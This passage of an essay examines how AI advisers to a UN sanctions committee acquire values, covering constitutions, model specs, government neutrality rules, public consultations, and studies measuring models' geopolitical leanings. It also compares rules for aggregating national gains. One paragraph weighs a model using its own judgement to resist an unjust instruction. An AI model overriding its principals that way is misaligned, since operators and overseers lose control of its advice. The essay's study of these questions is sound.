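in favour of the exemption, where a larger β holds the model closer to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1 the model would keep the raters' split of 70 to 30. With β = 0.2 the odds are about 69 to 1, so the model would support the exemption about 99 percent of the time. The committee would then get nearly the same answer whenever it asked, and would have no sign that three raters in ten disagreed.

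The developer also chooses the raters and writes their instructions. Companies rarely publish full details of either, so an outsider normally can't find out whether anyone from a country under sanctions took part. Some collections of ratings are available to researchers, and Kyrychenko and colleagues used five, but these aren't necessarily the ratings used to train any particular product.

### Turning principles into training

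Human ratings are expensive, and they don't record why people preferred an answer. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, introduced a method called Constitutional AI that instead relies on a set of written principles, called a constitution. A developer might turn the rule that an AI system should avoid sharing personal data into an instruction such as "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information." A model then compares pairs of responses under that instruction, and its choices replace human ratings.

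For the sanctions committee, a principle might be "Choose the response that gives more weight to the survival of civilians." Anyone could read that sentence and object to it, which is an advantage over thousands of unexplained ratings. But the wording alone doesn't determine how the trained model will behave. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and compared its choices with people's. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's preferences better than negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. After training, however, models followed the negative principles well and the positive ones poorly. Larger models may behave differently. If they don't, and a constitution includes both an instruction to care for civilians and a prohibition on helping an army get chemical weapons,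 the prohibition may have more effect.

Anthropic's current constitution is a long essay that mostly explains the company's reasoning and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote most of it, and several Claude models contributed. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. Outsiders can read the constitution but not all of the data Claude writes from it.

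They also can't tell from the text who has the power to change it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic has to be able to revise the document at this early stage, but points out that it does not address who must approve a revision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The process is broad within the company, but no government or foreign public has a vote in it.

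### What the rules require on political questions

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics by default. Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, represent several perspectives where there is no consensus, and generally not volunteer its political opinions. Anthropic concedes that its wider ethical aims are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions." Where neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, Anthropic hopes to make value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with."

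On the chlorine exemption, those stakeholders could be the committee's members, the populations of both countries or everyone who uses Claude, and each group might be comfortable with a different answer. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution, so a committee with a custom model couldn't assume that it applies.

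OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, two months after the previous revision. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the document is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The rule on objectivity remains. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer such a request from a guess about what they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat. That user should still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view. By the same rule, a diplomat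 from the sanctioning side should get the arguments both for and against the exemption.

The two companies also differ over how much moral judgement a model should exercise. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." It argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Its models are instead supposed to follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Anthropic also ranks its own authority above that of operators and users, but it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the October text with the earlier one and concluded that the contrast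 between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character had, if anything, widened.

OpenAI's approach makes it easier to say who is responsible for an answer, since somebody gave the instruction. It also makes the model more useful to a government that wants a one-sided case. A model with more judgement might resist an unjust instruction, but it would be relying on the idea of justice its developer taught it. Anthropic limits that independence for now by asking Claude to keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional, expected behaviour, and to raise concerns or decline a task before considering anything more drastic.

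Governments have started to set their own requirements. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. That December Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance for it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas." Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

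Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and they must write the principles into new contracts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its implementing policy in May. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

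The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap in the rule. A developer that deliberately taught its model to favour sanctions would break the rule, but one whose training text happened to favour them might not. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask for the results of bias tests, which could reveal a leaning whether or not it was intended. But people disagree about what counts as ideology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that biases AI systems at the expense of accuracy. If an AI adviser gave extra weight to a persecuted minority in the sanctioned country, some officials would see this as correcting for disadvantage and others as the bias that the order forbids.

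China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values." The Communist Party's official list of these twelve values includes both justice and patriotism. The measures prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests or harms the country's image, and they require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief and nationality. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical tests. Developers need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of them and no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer.

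An outsider can at least see from these rules which direction the state wants. A Chinese service could discuss chlorine for a distant country fairly freely, but would have much less room if the sanctions were aimed at Chinese officials. The American rules rest on the idea that a model can avoid taking sides. That works fairly well for an analyst, who can set out the arguments for and against an exemption without choosing between them. But an adviser has to recommend something, and a duty to present several perspectives doesn't determine which should prevail. The committee or its staff would have to supply a standard, most naturally in the operator's instructions.

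### The operator and the question

For the sanctions committee, the operator might be its secretariat or a firm that builds the adviser. One line of the operator's instructions, such as "Recommend refusal if any of the goods could reach the army," could affect the advice more than everything about balance in the developer's constitution. Anthropic lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that an operator can switch off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. Operators can also keep their instructions confidential. Claude may then decline to reveal them but should not deny that they exist. A delegation could therefore find out that the adviser had confidential instructions but not that they favoured refusal.

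OpenAI has promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity." System messages are the operator's instructions, and thezvi found this group of commitments unchanged in October. The promise doesn't cover what other companies or governments write when they build on OpenAI's models. Vought's guidance allows a US agency to ask a vendor for the instructions that govern answers where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, and to ask what a reseller has changed. A foreign delegation has no such right. If the committee published its adviser's instructions, every delegation could object to the line about refusal, but each would still need a way to confirm that the published version was the one in use.

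The official who asks the question also influences the answer through its wording. Two officials could ask about the same shipment in different ways. One might ask whether children should have clean water, and the other whether the Council should send chlorine to an army that has used it as a weapon. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response for the whole group, which makes its decisions "more like *policies* than individual choices." This should help delegations that send the same message get the same treatment, but it may not help when they word the question differently.

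This is the easiest influence for an outsider to test. Any delegation with access to the adviser could run the climate fund staff's repeated test with two wordings instead of two country names, without knowing anything about the training, though it would still have to decide which wording was fair.

### Attempts to let the public choose

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, had about 1,000 Americans help write a constitution for an AI model. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained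 on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics.

The direct effect on products seems to have been small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle, drawn from the experiment, encouraging respect for disability rights. The method also favours principles like this one, because a principle needs wide support to be included. A statement about whether to punish an aggressor when doing so would harm its civilians would probably divide the voters and be excluded. The public's constitution would so offer no guidance on the chlorine exemption, and the model would rely on its training text and its instructions. The researchers also had some influence through the rewriting. Everyone who voted lived in the United States, which imposes more sanctions than any other country.

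OpenAI calls its own efforts to gather public input collective alignment. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who were not a representative sample. In August 2025 OpenAI published another exercise, in which more than 1,000 people in different parts of the world ranked alternative answers to contested questions and explained their choices. OpenAI's staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and adopted some of them. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec and that its models do not fully follow it, so these changes to the document are weak evidence of a change in the models' behaviour.

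The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues, repeated surveys that each ask roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI. These are the most international of the three efforts and the least tied to any particular model. The project publishes the answers, but developers are free to ignore them.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate an opinion held by most of humanity, but too small to represent individual countries. If organisers chose people in proportion to population, a country of one million would have about 0.12 participants on average, so most countries of that size would have none. If they chose equal numbers from each of the UN's 193 members, each country would have about five. Neither sample would contain enough people from the sanctioned country to show what its population thought about the exemption.

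Anthropic has also consulted people it selected itself. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Participants in meetings in late March told Scientific American that the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution. In W Magazine's interview *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell said she hoped to consult as widely as possible, starting with the main religious and political groups in the United States and then moving on to other countries. As an example of what such people notice, she said that Claude tends to be cautious about religion when it discusses grief, although many believers would find it helpful to have their tradition acknowledged.

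A consultation like this can find a blind spot that a survey would miss, since a survey only covers the questions its designers thought to ask. But the people consulted cannot require a change. Askell's order of expansion would also leave citizens of a sanctioned country waiting for some time, even though Claude might already be advising on their water supply.

### National models and a shared adviser

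A government that distrusts how foreign developers choose a model's values can build its own model. This approach, known as sovereign AI, gives a state or its own institutions control over the training, the computers and the rules of use. A national model can learn from archives and languages that foreign developers neglect, and no foreign company can withdraw it or rewrite its constitution. A domestic parliament or court could also oversee it, but this depends on the country's institutions. A government without an effective opposition would gain a model whose values nobody else in the country could question.

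The American guidance shows that governments already take foreign influence on models seriously. Vought lets agencies ask a vendor which training took place outside the United States and where, and whether the vendor modified the model to comply with another government's regulations. A developer that adapted a model to China's rules might have to disclose this to an American agency. A Chinese ministry would have equally good reason to ask about changes made for the US government.

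Neither set of rules would directly govern a private adviser to the sanctions committee. The American guidance applies to what federal agencies buy, and the Chinese measures apply to services for the public in China. But the committee would probably start from a commercial model that its developer had already shaped with its main markets in mind.

If each state relied on a national model, the committee would lose much of what a shared adviser could offer. Fifteen delegations could arrive with fifteen analyses of the chlorine shipment, each from a model controlled by that delegation's government. States that couldn't afford to train a model would have to use an ally's and accept that model's values. Delegations would also be less willing to tell an AI mediator the least they would accept if a rival state had built it.

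National models could still be useful as a check. The committee could give all of them the same evidence and see where their answers differ. If models from rival countries estimated that the army had taken a tenth of earlier shipments, their agreement would be more persuasive than one model's estimate, though less so if they were all trained on the same news reports. If they gave the same estimate but different recommendations on the exemption, the delegations would at least know that their dispute was about how much risk to accept for the sake of clean water.

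States could also share a model and write its instructions together. With an open model such as Apertus, each delegation could inspect the model and run its own copy, and the delegations would have to agree on a page of principles instead of a whole training process. The model would keep the leanings from its original training, so the delegations would have to measure those first. They would also need a procedure for settling the text, which could take as long to agree on as the method for choosing the judges of a permanent court.

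## How current models judge countries and UN resolutions

Delegations that plan to share an AI adviser would want to know its leanings before they write its instructions. Researchers have measured such leanings mainly by showing a model a proposal and asking whether it should pass, or by asking it about countries, for example which of two is less cooperative or how one of them would vote.

Tests of how models judge countries and resolutions appear to conflict, largely because they define "unbiased" differently. When four leading models voted on General Assembly resolutions, all of their voting records were further from that of the United States than from that of any other permanent member of the Security Council. When other models answered questions about the permanent members, they tended to favour the United States, the United Kingdom and France over China and Russia.

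### Four models vote in the General Assembly

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full text of all 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in its regular sessions from 1946 to 2025 and on which states split in a recorded vote. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chat model of the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The prompt told the models to judge each proposal only on its content and not to assume that they represented any country. They had to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

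GPT-5 supported 97.3 percent of the UN resolutions, Gemini 88.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 77.8 percent and DeepSeek 37.8 percent. The high figures are partly explained by the fact that a majority of states had already voted for every resolution in the set. For comparison, Mexico supported 92.6 percent, China 84.8 percent and India 82.6 percent.

Chupilkin compared the models with states using two measures. The simpler one, called the S-score, counts opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. For a model and a state that both voted on *N* resolutions, it is

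S = 1 − (sum of the squared differences between their votes) / (4*N*)

Suppose the model supports the first three of four resolutions and abstains on the last, while the state supports the first, opposes the second and abstains on the other two. The differences are 0, 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 5, and the score is 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69. Identical records score 1 and directly opposite ones score 0.

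The S-score is easy to understand, but it tends to be high for anyone who usually votes yes. A program that always answered "support" would score at least 0.926 with Mexico. GPT-5's closest match is Timor-Leste, at 0.982, probably more because both often vote yes than because they share an outlook.

The other measure places states and models on a line. It assumes that each has a position θ, called its ideal point, and that each resolution has a number β for how strongly it separates the two ends of the line. An actor's inclination to support a resolution is then

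β × θ + random noise

The actor supports the resolution if this total is above one cutoff, opposes it if the total is below another, and otherwise abstains. A computer searches for the positions, β values and cutoffs that best fit all the votes. Votes on a resolution with a β near zero provide almost no information about anyone's position, so they have little effect on the estimates.

For example, suppose a resolution has β = −1, a support cutoff of −0.3 and an opposition cutoff of −1. An actor at −0.2, roughly GPT-5's average position since 2001, would support it about 69 percent of the time. An actor at 2.2, roughly where the United States is, would support it 3 percent of the time and oppose it 88 percent of the time.

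The table gives the main results. Distances are between ideal points, averaged over 2001 to 2025. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, all resolutions | 97.3% | 88.5% | 77.8% | 37.8% |
| Support where the US voted no and China and Russia yes | 96.1% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 36.1% |
| Support on all other resolutions | 98.1% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 38.9% |
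| Nearest permanent member | Russia (0.25) | Russia (0.14) | Russia (0.18) | France (0.41) |
| Distance from the US | 2.41 | 2.27 | 2.01 | 1.46 |

Three of the four models come from American companies, yet all three are closest to Russia and far from the United States. This doesn't mean that they share Russia's aims. By the S-score, the same three models are closest to China, which suggests that the closest country depends on the method. Their distance from the United States is more robust, since both measures show it. Chupilkin also repeated the analysis with an older set of country votes, ending in 2012, and each model's closest country stayed the same.

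The content of the resolutions offers a likely explanation. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against. It calls hunger a violation of human dignity, but it also contains disputed provisions on trade, finance and technology transfer. A 2024 resolution against an arms race in outer space welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia, and 50 states opposed it. A model that must answer in one word and has no government's interests to consider may approve the stated goal and accept the other provisions with it, whereas the American delegation votes on the whole package.

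DeepSeek's position is harder to explain. Although a Chinese company built it, it is closest to France, and by the S-score it agrees with China least of the five permanent members. This may be because it votes no often, rather than because it is pro-Western. It supported 36.1 percent of the resolutions that the United States opposed and 38.9 percent of the others, so the US position seems to make little difference to its votes. The United States voted no on at least 2,104 of the 5,555 resolutions, so a model that often votes no will look more American than one that rarely does. Claude Sonnet distinguished most between the two groups. Its support was about 20 points lower on resolutions where the United States stood against China and Russia, mainly because it abstained on 637 of them.

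The study has important limits. It covers only texts that passed, so it can't show how the models would respond to a proposal that most states rejected. Each model answered once per resolution, in English, with settings that allow some randomness. The prompt included the resolution's title, date and UN reference number, which might have helped a model recall how states had voted. Newer models have since replaced all four. A single line also can't show how positions vary by issue, so a model placed near Russia on average could still give answers opposed to Russia's position on Ukraine.

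An earlier test gave a different picture of some models. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,602 General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

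If a model votes yes on 95 of 100 resolutions and a state votes yes on 80, with no abstentions, they will agree on about 77 by chance. If they do agree on 77, kappa is zero, although the S-score is 0.77.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China. Only Gemini disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations in its agreement with the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far from the United States in both studies. The other results are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues used different versions of the models, gave them short descriptions instead of full texts, and told them to vote as the delegate of an unnamed country.

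### Questions about the permanent members

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, asked about the countries themselves. They used 722 records from the Security Council and four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3, most of them smaller or older than Chupilkin's. Their five tests differ a good deal:

- The model says which of two permanent members is more irresponsible or uncooperative.
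- It ranks all five by their contribution to a topic such as human rights, or by who is the worst actor.
- It votes on a failed draft as the representative of a named country.
- It reads a resolution that passed, is told that a veto defeated it, and guesses who cast the veto.
- It writes neutral headlines about a failed draft, which software compares with headlines slanted for or against each country.

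Choi and colleagues report that, overall, the models lean towards the United States, the United Kingdom and France and against China and Russia. The ranking test, which covered four models and seven topics, gives the clearest support. The models placed the United States higher than its voting record would suggest in 27 of 28 cases, and placed China lower in 27 of 28.

These figures account for the voting record through a baseline that the researchers devised. It gives a country 0.5 points for voting in favour of a failed draft, nothing for abstaining and −1 for voting against. They then adjust the points according to how often the country sponsors drafts on the topic, reasoning that voting for one's own proposal is partly self-interested. A country that sponsors 80 percent of the drafts gets only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a yes vote and loses 0.8 for a no vote. One that sponsors 10 percent gets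 0.45 for a yes and loses 0.1 for a no. For the same votes, the formula therefore favours countries that write few drafts over those that write many, such as the Western permanent members.

China comes first in this baseline on six of the seven topics, including human rights, and the United States comes fourth or fifth on all seven. A program that ranked the five countries at random would place China lower than the baseline in about 21 of 28 cases and the United States higher in about 19, because a country near one end of a ranking has more room to move toward the other. The models did each in 27 cases, so there probably is a lean relative to the baseline, but it is less striking than it first appears. Someone who doubts that China contributes most to human rights would also question whether the models were wrong to rank it lower.

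The veto test has a similar weakness. No permanent member voted against any of the resolutions, so Choi and colleagues count every answer that names a country as a sign of bias, but the question requires the model to name one. Mistral named Russia in about 89 percent of its answers, Llama in 68 percent and Qwen in 54 percent. Those answers could reflect the Council's history, since Russia declined to support 68 American-sponsored drafts between 1994 and 2024. GPT-4o-mini instead named the United States about 60 percent of the time and Russia 37 percent.

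Differences in the headlines were small. The models' neutral headlines were slightly closer to the hostile ones for Russia and to the friendly ones for France. The models had seen how each country voted, so accurate headlines about Russian vetoes could account for some of this difference.

### How the same model could produce both results

In the vote simulation, a country's score rises by one point each time a model predicts that it voted for a draft it actually voted against, and falls by one point for the opposite mistake. Errors involving an abstention count for half a point. Over 66 failed drafts, the United States scored between 16 and 24.5, depending on the model. Choi and colleagues call this a supportive bias towards the United States, because the models made it look more willing to pass resolutions than it was.

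Suppose the United States vetoes a draft resolution on food aid that a model rates favourably. With no national role, the model supports the draft, which places it further from the United States. Asked to vote as the American representative, it may again vote yes, on the assumption that a reasonable country would support the draft. Choi and colleagues would record this second vote as a bias in favour of the United States. A single tendency to approve of well-meaning texts, and to expect others to approve of them, would therefore count against the United States in one study and for it in the other.

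Some of the other scores also fit a general tendency to answer yes. Three of the four models predicted more yes votes from China than it cast, contrary to the general summary. Nearly all the predictions for ten elected members of the Council, such as Japan, Ghana and Switzerland, were also too favourable. GPT-4o-mini's error for Japan was about 0.22 points per draft, close to its 0.26 for France. But the same model scored −30 for both China and Russia, so it must have predicted far more opposition from them than they showed. A general tendency to answer yes can't explain those scores, which look more like the result of a stereotype of the two countries.

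The explanation is a guess until someone runs both tests on the same models. A person can also approve of what the Assembly says about food and think well of the United States, as many people do.

### Predicting votes and giving advice

A model can predict a state's position without sharing it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNBench, a test built from Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. In one of its four tasks, the model reads a draft resolution and predicts how a named member voted. Of the 17,430 votes, 17,020 were in favour, so a program that always predicted yes would be right 97.6 percent of the time but would miss every veto.

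Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for yes votes, no votes and abstentions. Always predicting yes would score 0.33. GPT-4o scored 0.677 in the detailed results, but the main text gives 0.823, apparently because two columns were swapped. It scored 0.675 on drafts from before its training data ended and 0.528 on later ones, which suggests that some of its success came from memorization. It also did worse on drafts by Western states (0.537) than on others (0.690). A small delegation could use such a tool to find likely allies, but should not rely on it to foresee a veto.

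Advice is harder to assess because there is no record of correct advice to compare it with. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios with blanks for the countries. In one, a state has declared a border treaty unequal and therefore void, and the disputed land holds important resources. The model must advise the state either to accept the treaty or to send troops into the area. The researchers filled the blanks with different countries to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

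The models generally recommended less force and less foreign intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. When the only options were force or no force, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama 3.1 recommended force to the American and British governments more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. When a threat of force was also an option, the smaller Llama 3.1 recommended actual force far more often than the larger version did.

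Some scenarios suited only certain countries, so Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis with scenarios that all five main countries shared. The results were largely the same, so the uneven scenarios don't explain them, but this doesn't show whom the advice favours. A model that recommends that the United States attack may be treating American force as more legitimate, or may be reflecting how often American officials have chosen it. It could also be giving the United States worse advice. The researchers say their test has no correct answers and present it as a way to find risks.

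Another approach is to infer what a model values from many choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which involved saving lives in different countries. If a model is indifferent between saving three people in one country and one person in another, its implied exchange rate is three to one. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. Few people would defend an adviser that used such rates to divide aid money. However, the models had to pick one outcome, and a small but consistent preference in forced choices may not carry over to a real recommendation, where a model could say that the lives count equally.

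### Tests of newer models

Studies that include models from 2026 still find that models treat countries unevenly, though the size and direction of the difference depend on the task. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. Each request had two versions, one with a user from one country and an affected party from another, and one with the nationalities switched. The researchers counted how often the models refused.

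The models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. This difference arose mostly because the models did little to protect American targets, which is loosely in line with GPT-4o's exchange rates. When the user would gain power and nobody would lose any, the models favoured Americans instead. Swapping one side of the US–China divide for the other changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, too little for an official making one request to notice. A bias of that size could still matter across millions of requests, or if someone learned which nationality to claim.

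Martorell and colleagues expected Chinese and American models to favour their own countries, and found no sign of it. Chupilkin's results also give little reason to infer a model's leanings from its developer's country. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It had models describe many political figures, and found that models from different regions differed systematically in how favourable their descriptions were. Both findings may be right, because a description of a politician leaves much more room for a national viewpoint than a one-word vote or a refusal. A government choosing a model for its foreign ministry would do better to test it on the ministry's own tasks than to rely on where it was made.

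Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested models on a task closer to a judge's work. They wrote 61 scenarios about war crimes, aggression and other breaches of international law, then swapped the attacker and the victim while keeping every other fact the same. The model had to classify the act in law, rate its severity, and argue for each side. Another model then compared its answers to the two versions on five points, including loaded language and the legal standards applied, and scored each point from 0 (no difference) to 3, for a maximum total of 15.

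Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so the researchers also tested invented countries and real pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these comparison pairs. The extra unevenness ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, both released in 2026. For some models, much of it came from refusing to answer, or disputing the facts, for only one of the two countries. An AI system helping an international court could cause harm this way by giving one side a legal argument and refusing to give the other one.

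Abboud and colleagues checked the scores using a second judging model and two human readers, and by hiding the countries' names from the judge. Their main findings held up. On their own, the scores measure how unequal the treatment is, not which country benefits.

Several other studies show how easily a measured leaning can change:

- Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, kept a policy the same and changed only the country that endorsed it, and the models' ratings changed. Asking for a justification could change the rating too.
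- Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question.
- Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that the French model Mistral favoured France only when they asked in French. They trace such leanings to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to answer.
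- *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much less variation between English, Russian and Chinese, but a large effect of the task. Models associated rich Western countries with credibility, yet when the question was about breaches of international law, they were harsher on powerful states, Western or not.

The last result is another reason not to call a model simply pro-Western or anti-Western. A model might rate an American forecast of crop failures as more reliable than a Nigerian one and also be more likely to flag the United States for breaking the law.

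### Biased compared with what?

Measuring bias requires a reference for what an unbiased answer would be. Choi and colleagues distinguish two such references, the real world and an ideal in which everyone is treated equally. For countries they choose the real world, arguing that states do behave differently and that ignoring this would make a model less useful. This is sensible for predictions. If one government has broken ten ceasefires and another has broken one, an analyst who gives both the same chance of keeping the next is wrong.

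Judging governments by their records suits some tasks but not others. Suppose two governments blockade a port in exactly the same way, and a court asks whether the blockades are legal. Neither government's record should change the answer unless the law makes it relevant. Equal treatment is the right standard here, and the name-swapping test of Abboud and colleagues fits it well. The same model may have to meet both standards, depending on the task.

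A model that matches states' votes is also only as fair as those states. To score perfectly on UNBench, it would have to predict every self-interested veto. Those predictions would be useful to a negotiator, but people would not want an impartial adviser to recommend the same vetoes.

World opinion is a third possible reference, and researchers have used it less. Zhang and colleagues gave their models parts of the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of about 97,000 people surveyed from 2017 to 2022. The models were more accepting of abortion than most respondents, and all but Qwen were more accepting of euthanasia. This counts as a bias only if one thinks a model should reflect what most people believe. The majority can be wrong, or prejudiced against a particular country.

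A majority of people can also support a resolution that most states vote against. If 70 percent of people support a resolution in a country of one billion, and 30 percent do in each of nine countries of ten million, then about two-thirds of all the people support it. But if every government follows its own majority, the resolution loses nine to one. A model that supports the resolution agrees with most people but disagrees with most states, and a researcher could publish either result as a measure of the model's bias.

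Equal treatment would not settle that case, because it only requires that the answer stay the same when the countries trade places. A model that supported every resolution would pass this test, and so would a model that opposed every one. The test can reveal favouritism between countries, but it can't be used to decide how much weight to give to food, sovereignty or peace.

Anyone combining several models still has to choose a reference. Chupilkin warns that models with a shared tendency can reinforce one another. In his data, GPT-5 and Gemini both supported at least 85 percent of the resolutions, so a majority vote among those two and Claude Sonnet would have passed at least that many, however often Claude Sonnet objected.

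## How the decision rule changes the outcome

Suppose delegations had an AI adviser with no stake in the result and none of the leanings that researchers have measured. Even if it had every relevant fact, including how much people would gain from each possible treaty, it couldn't recommend any of them until someone specified how to weigh one country's gain against another's.

For example, suppose three states share a river and have three draft treaties to choose from. The table shows how much better off each person would be under each treaty than with no agreement. We assume for now that a unit of benefit means the same to everyone.

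| State | People | Treaty X | Treaty Y | Treaty Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 40 million | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 10 million | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain of all people, in millions of units | 650 | 440 | 450 | X |
| Product of the three states' gains | 6 | 40 | 27 | Y |
| Majority of states, comparing two treaties at a time | loses to both | beats both | beats X only | Y |
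| Smallest gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | Z |

People in A get 6, 2 or 3 depending on which rule the adviser follows, although all the rules use the same facts and none specifies a state to favour.

### The total, the worst off and Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total welfare, so it favours X (100 × 6 + 40 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 650). The maximin rule ranks them by how well the worst-off party does. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle, but applied it to basic goods such as income rather than to welfare.

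The best-known argument for adding up welfare is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It also assumes that the planner, here the AI adviser, ranks gambles by expected utility and follows any preference that everyone shares. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, which *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) writes as

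w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_N u_N(x) + b

The same work shows that the planner's ranking stays close to a weighted sum if it departs only slightly from unanimous preferences.

The example of the river states shows why the theorem rules out maximin. Consider a gamble with a 70 percent chance of Y and a 30 percent chance of X. The expected gains are 3.2 in A, 3.8 in B and 3.1 in C, so all three states prefer the gamble to Z. A maximin planner could find the smallest gain in each outcome and then average, which gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. It would then choose Z, against every state's wishes. Or it could average each state's gains first, which gives a smallest gain of 3.1, and accept the gamble. But it would then value the gamble more than either X or Y, and nobody who follows expected utility values a gamble more than its best possible outcome. A sum with positive weights can't favour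 Z, because it ranks the gamble above Z, as every state does, and so must rank X or Y above Z too.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a good reason to reject Z. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner can reasonably prefer a gamble to both of its outcomes, because the gamble gives each side a chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his paper among many about what the theorem means for ethics and how it treats distribution.

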